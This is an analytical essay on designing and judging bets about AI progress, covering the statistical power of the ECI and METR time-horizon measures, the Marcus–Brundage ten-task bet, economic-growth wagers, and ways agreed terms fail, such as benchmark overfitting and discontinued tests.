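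Epoch AI's 90% intervals for the ECI scores of the leading mid-2026 models extend about 3 points in each direction. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors each way, so the standard error σ is about 1.8 points.

The natural unit for time horizons is the doubling. After its March correction, METR gave Opus 4.6 a 95% interval of about 5 to 66 hours, which covers 3.7 doublings. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so σ is about 0.95 doublings. The old rate is one doubling every 3.6 months, as reported by Kinniment and colleagues.

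| | ECI | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Old rate | 14 points a year | 1 doubling per 3.6 months |
| Halved rate | 7 points a year | 1 doubling per 7.2 months |
| Standard error of one model | 1.8 points | 0.95 doublings |
| Standard error of the difference | 2.6 points | 1.3 doublings |
| Shortfall needed | 5.2 points | 2.7 doublings |
| Shortfall added each month | 0.58 points | 0.14 doublings |
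| Waiting time | about 9 months | about 19 months |

Even then, the two sides would have only a 50% chance of detecting a real halving, because random error can make the measured shortfall smaller than the true one. To detect it four times out of five, they would have to wait about a year using the ECI or 27 months using time horizons. ErnestScribbler found that uncertainty in the human timings widens the intervals for time horizons by 14%, which would lengthen the 19-month wait to 22 months.

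*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* gives a real example of how little a comparison of two models can show. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4 and was obviously more capable, yet METR's intervals for the two overlap substantially.

Assuming independent errors probably overstates these waits. METR says that errors in comparing two models are a bit smaller than their separate intervals suggest, because the models' results are correlated. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the waits would fall to about 6 and 14 months. But models would scatter around the trend line even if they were measured perfectly, which makes the waits longer.

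Fitting a line to many models gives an answer sooner because errors in individual scores partly cancel out. With ten evenly spaced models, a halving of the rate of improvement on the ECI would be detectable after about six months instead of nine. Epoch AI's table has only 13 record-setting reasoning models in 21 months, which is too few for this, so the example terms count all the main releases from three companies. Extra models help less if their scores share the same errors.

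With ten models spread over 2027, the 90% interval for the new rate would extend about 3 points above and below the estimate. If progress really halved, the result under the example terms would be "supported" about 60% of the time and "undecided" nearly all the rest. A two-year test would almost always produce a verdict.

### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on 30 December 2024, sets out the terms of a bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, and Marcus wins if it can do fewer.

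Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, which would be a fair bet for someone 91% sure of winning. But both promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the result only determines who chooses the charity. In early 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

A panel of judges chosen by mutual agreement has broad discretion and can take months to decide. The terms allow roughly $1 million of compute and ten person-weeks per task, and rule out using ten completely separate systems. The standings below are estimates from public evidence in December 2026, not rulings by the judges.

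| Task | Standing | Main evidence or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including when to laugh | Open | The judges would need to test it on an unseen film |
| Read a new novel and answer questions about it | Probably feasible | Metaculus forecasters gave this a 99% chance before 2030 |
| Write biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality | Open | Software can help check the facts, but the prose must also be good enough |
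| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Partly shown | Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, but the game isn't new |
| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | Probably feasible | An agent can look up every case, but lawyers would have to judge the argument |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Disputable | Agents have written programs this large, but "bug-free" is a very strict standard |
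| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Not shown | Agents' writing was still poor in August 2026 |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Not shown | The same weakness in writing |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries | Disputable | AI has solved major open problems in mathematics, which has no Nobel Prize |
| Turn published proofs into machine-checkable form | Probably feasible | Agents write machine-checked proofs, but the agreed test requires 20 successes out of 20 |

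The evidence on games, writing and mathematics comes mainly from Planned Obsolescence (2026), which in August scored ten forecasts made in January. It found that agents still played the card game Slay the Spire well below the level of a top human, winning 6 of 10 runs at the easiest setting and none of 21 at a harder one. For code, Cotra pointed in March to agents that had built a C compiler, "not perfectly" but better than most people expected.

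If AI can't write prize-worthy books or screenplays by the end of 2027, Brundage wins only if it can do all eight other tasks. The result could then depend on how strictly the judges interpret "bug-free" or "Nobel-caliber", the two phrases in the list that most need a definition.

The bet is about what AI can do on a given date, not how fast it is improving. If Brundage wins, AI will have become good at a wide range of difficult tasks, but scaling may not be the reason, because the terms don't restrict how developers build their systems. Marcus could win even after a year of record progress if AI still can't write an Oscar-calibre screenplay.

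A forecast for an earlier date would have tested the pace of progress a little better. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes one from 2025, in which Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of that year.

### Bets on the economy

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out unusually careful terms for a wager agreed in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 that US output per person would grow at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and one other person bet $240,000 against it. Together, the two stakes imply a 20% chance of such growth.

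The bet's terms name the official data series, adjusted for inflation, and measure growth from the highest level reached at least a year earlier. If output per person fell from 100 to 85 in a recession and returned to 100 a year later, that 18% growth wouldn't count, because output would be no higher than its previous peak. If an early estimate shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties wait for the statisticians' third estimate, and later revisions can't reopen a settled bet. The main weakness is that the parties won't choose a neutral arbiter until a dispute arises.

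A win for MacAskill's side would be strong evidence of some enormous economic change, although the terms don't require AI to have caused it. There would be very little evidence about scaling if Moll's side won, because it would win even if growth in the United States reached 10% in a year, which would be extraordinary.

Remmelt and Marcus, in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, chose revenue instead. (This Marcus is a trader and forecaster, not Gary Marcus.) Remmelt would win $25,000 if at least two of three things happened by the end of 2026, and would otherwise lose $5,000:

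- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 was below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 was below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data-centre revenue fell below $8.5 billion in any quarter.

OpenAI and Anthropic have earned far more than these amounts, so Remmelt has in effect lost. But the bet barely tested Remmelt's view. Remmelt expected a crash by 2029, most plausibly in investment, and thought subscription income might mostly hold up.

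The two had tried to find a measure of investment. Remmelt proposed the amount that OpenAI or Anthropic raised in its next funding round, but a company could trigger that condition just by raising a small extra sum. They also considered total venture capital deals, but one large investment in an unrelated company could distort the total. Revenue was easier to verify but was the wrong measure for Remmelt's claim.

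The writer Freddie deBoer offered the blogger Scott Alexander a bet that the US economy would stay "normal" until February 2029. He chose economic indicators because, he says, terms such as AGI let people endlessly change the criteria (quoted in Kling, *AI and the Economy*). Some of the bet's conditions, listed by zeshen, are very loose. They allow unemployment to reach 18% and total output to grow by 35% in three years, or about 10.5% a year, so deBoer could win during the fastest growth in modern American history.

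But deBoer wins only if every condition holds. If there were ten independent conditions, each 95% likely to hold, the chance of all ten holding would be only 60%. Traders on Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* put deBoer's chance at 61% in February 2026. zeshen expected most of the conditions to hold but doubted the condition that no occupational category would lose half its jobs, because some categories are small. DeBoer could lose the bet because of a decline in one small occupation, even if the decline had nothing to do with AI.

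*I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$ that the unemployment rate* (Grilo, 2025) describes a simpler bet on whether average US unemployment in 2027 will exceed 8%. One condition is easier to judge than a long list, but an ordinary recession could push unemployment above 8% even if AI had stalled, and employers could keep hiring while models improved rapidly.

### How agreed terms still fail

People can change a measure after seeing the results without meaning to cheat. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter, scored a forecast that AI probably wouldn't write a publishable paper for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference in 2026. By August, agents had solved more than a dozen open problems, but several people doubted that agents could explain their results well enough to write such a paper. The newsletter called the result ambiguous, then said AI had beaten the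 forecast "in spirit", since the author had mostly been thinking about the mathematics. That reading is reasonable, but someone on the other side of a bet could equally insist on the paper. The judge should first give a verdict on the original wording, then a separate one on what the parties meant.

Changes to a measure or threshold are less of a problem if both sides publish them before they know the result. Marcus and Brundage narrowed their proof task after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. The revised task covers only proofs that build on mathematics in machine-readable libraries, or that require a limited amount of reading beyond those libraries.

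Companies may also start training for the chosen test, which could hide a slowdown. METR notes that developers can train on any task that software can grade, so it is hard to write such tasks so that scores on them don't overstate real-world performance. One safeguard is to write fresh tasks of the same kind just before the closing date and give them to both old and new models. Suppose an old model scores 40% on both sets, and a new one scores 60% on the original tasks but 45% on the fresh ones. The real gain is probably closer to 5 points than 20.

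Companies can also stop reporting scores on a test before a bet closes. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* describes a bet offered by Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu. One of its conditions was a score above 80% on every MMLU task by 1 January 2026. By April 2026, according to Lee, companies had stopped reporting MMLU scores, which had levelled off near the ceiling set by errors in about 6.5% of the questions. The overall scores they had published wouldn't have settled the condition anyway, because it required a score for every task. The terms of a bet should therefore specify who will run the test and who will pay for it.

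Replacing a test can change the trend as well as the latest score. When METR moved to its larger task set in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. If a replacement is unavoidable, several models should take both tests so that the judge can separate the effect of the new test from progress in the models. Extending a test is expensive. Lee estimates that timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000. In March, Cotra doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to measure agents' horizons through the end of the year. If nobody can run the agreed test, the verdict should be "undecided".

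Finally, two measures can agree because they share a flaw. Suppose each gives the wrong verdict 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong only 4% of the time, but if one flaw causes all the errors, both will be wrong 20% of the time and the second measure adds nothing. The ECI and METR's time horizon carry this risk because both rely heavily on programming. The time horizons that Naam projected from ECI scores can't confirm the ECI at all. A better second measure would use different tasks and a different grading method, such as freelance projects that people grade.
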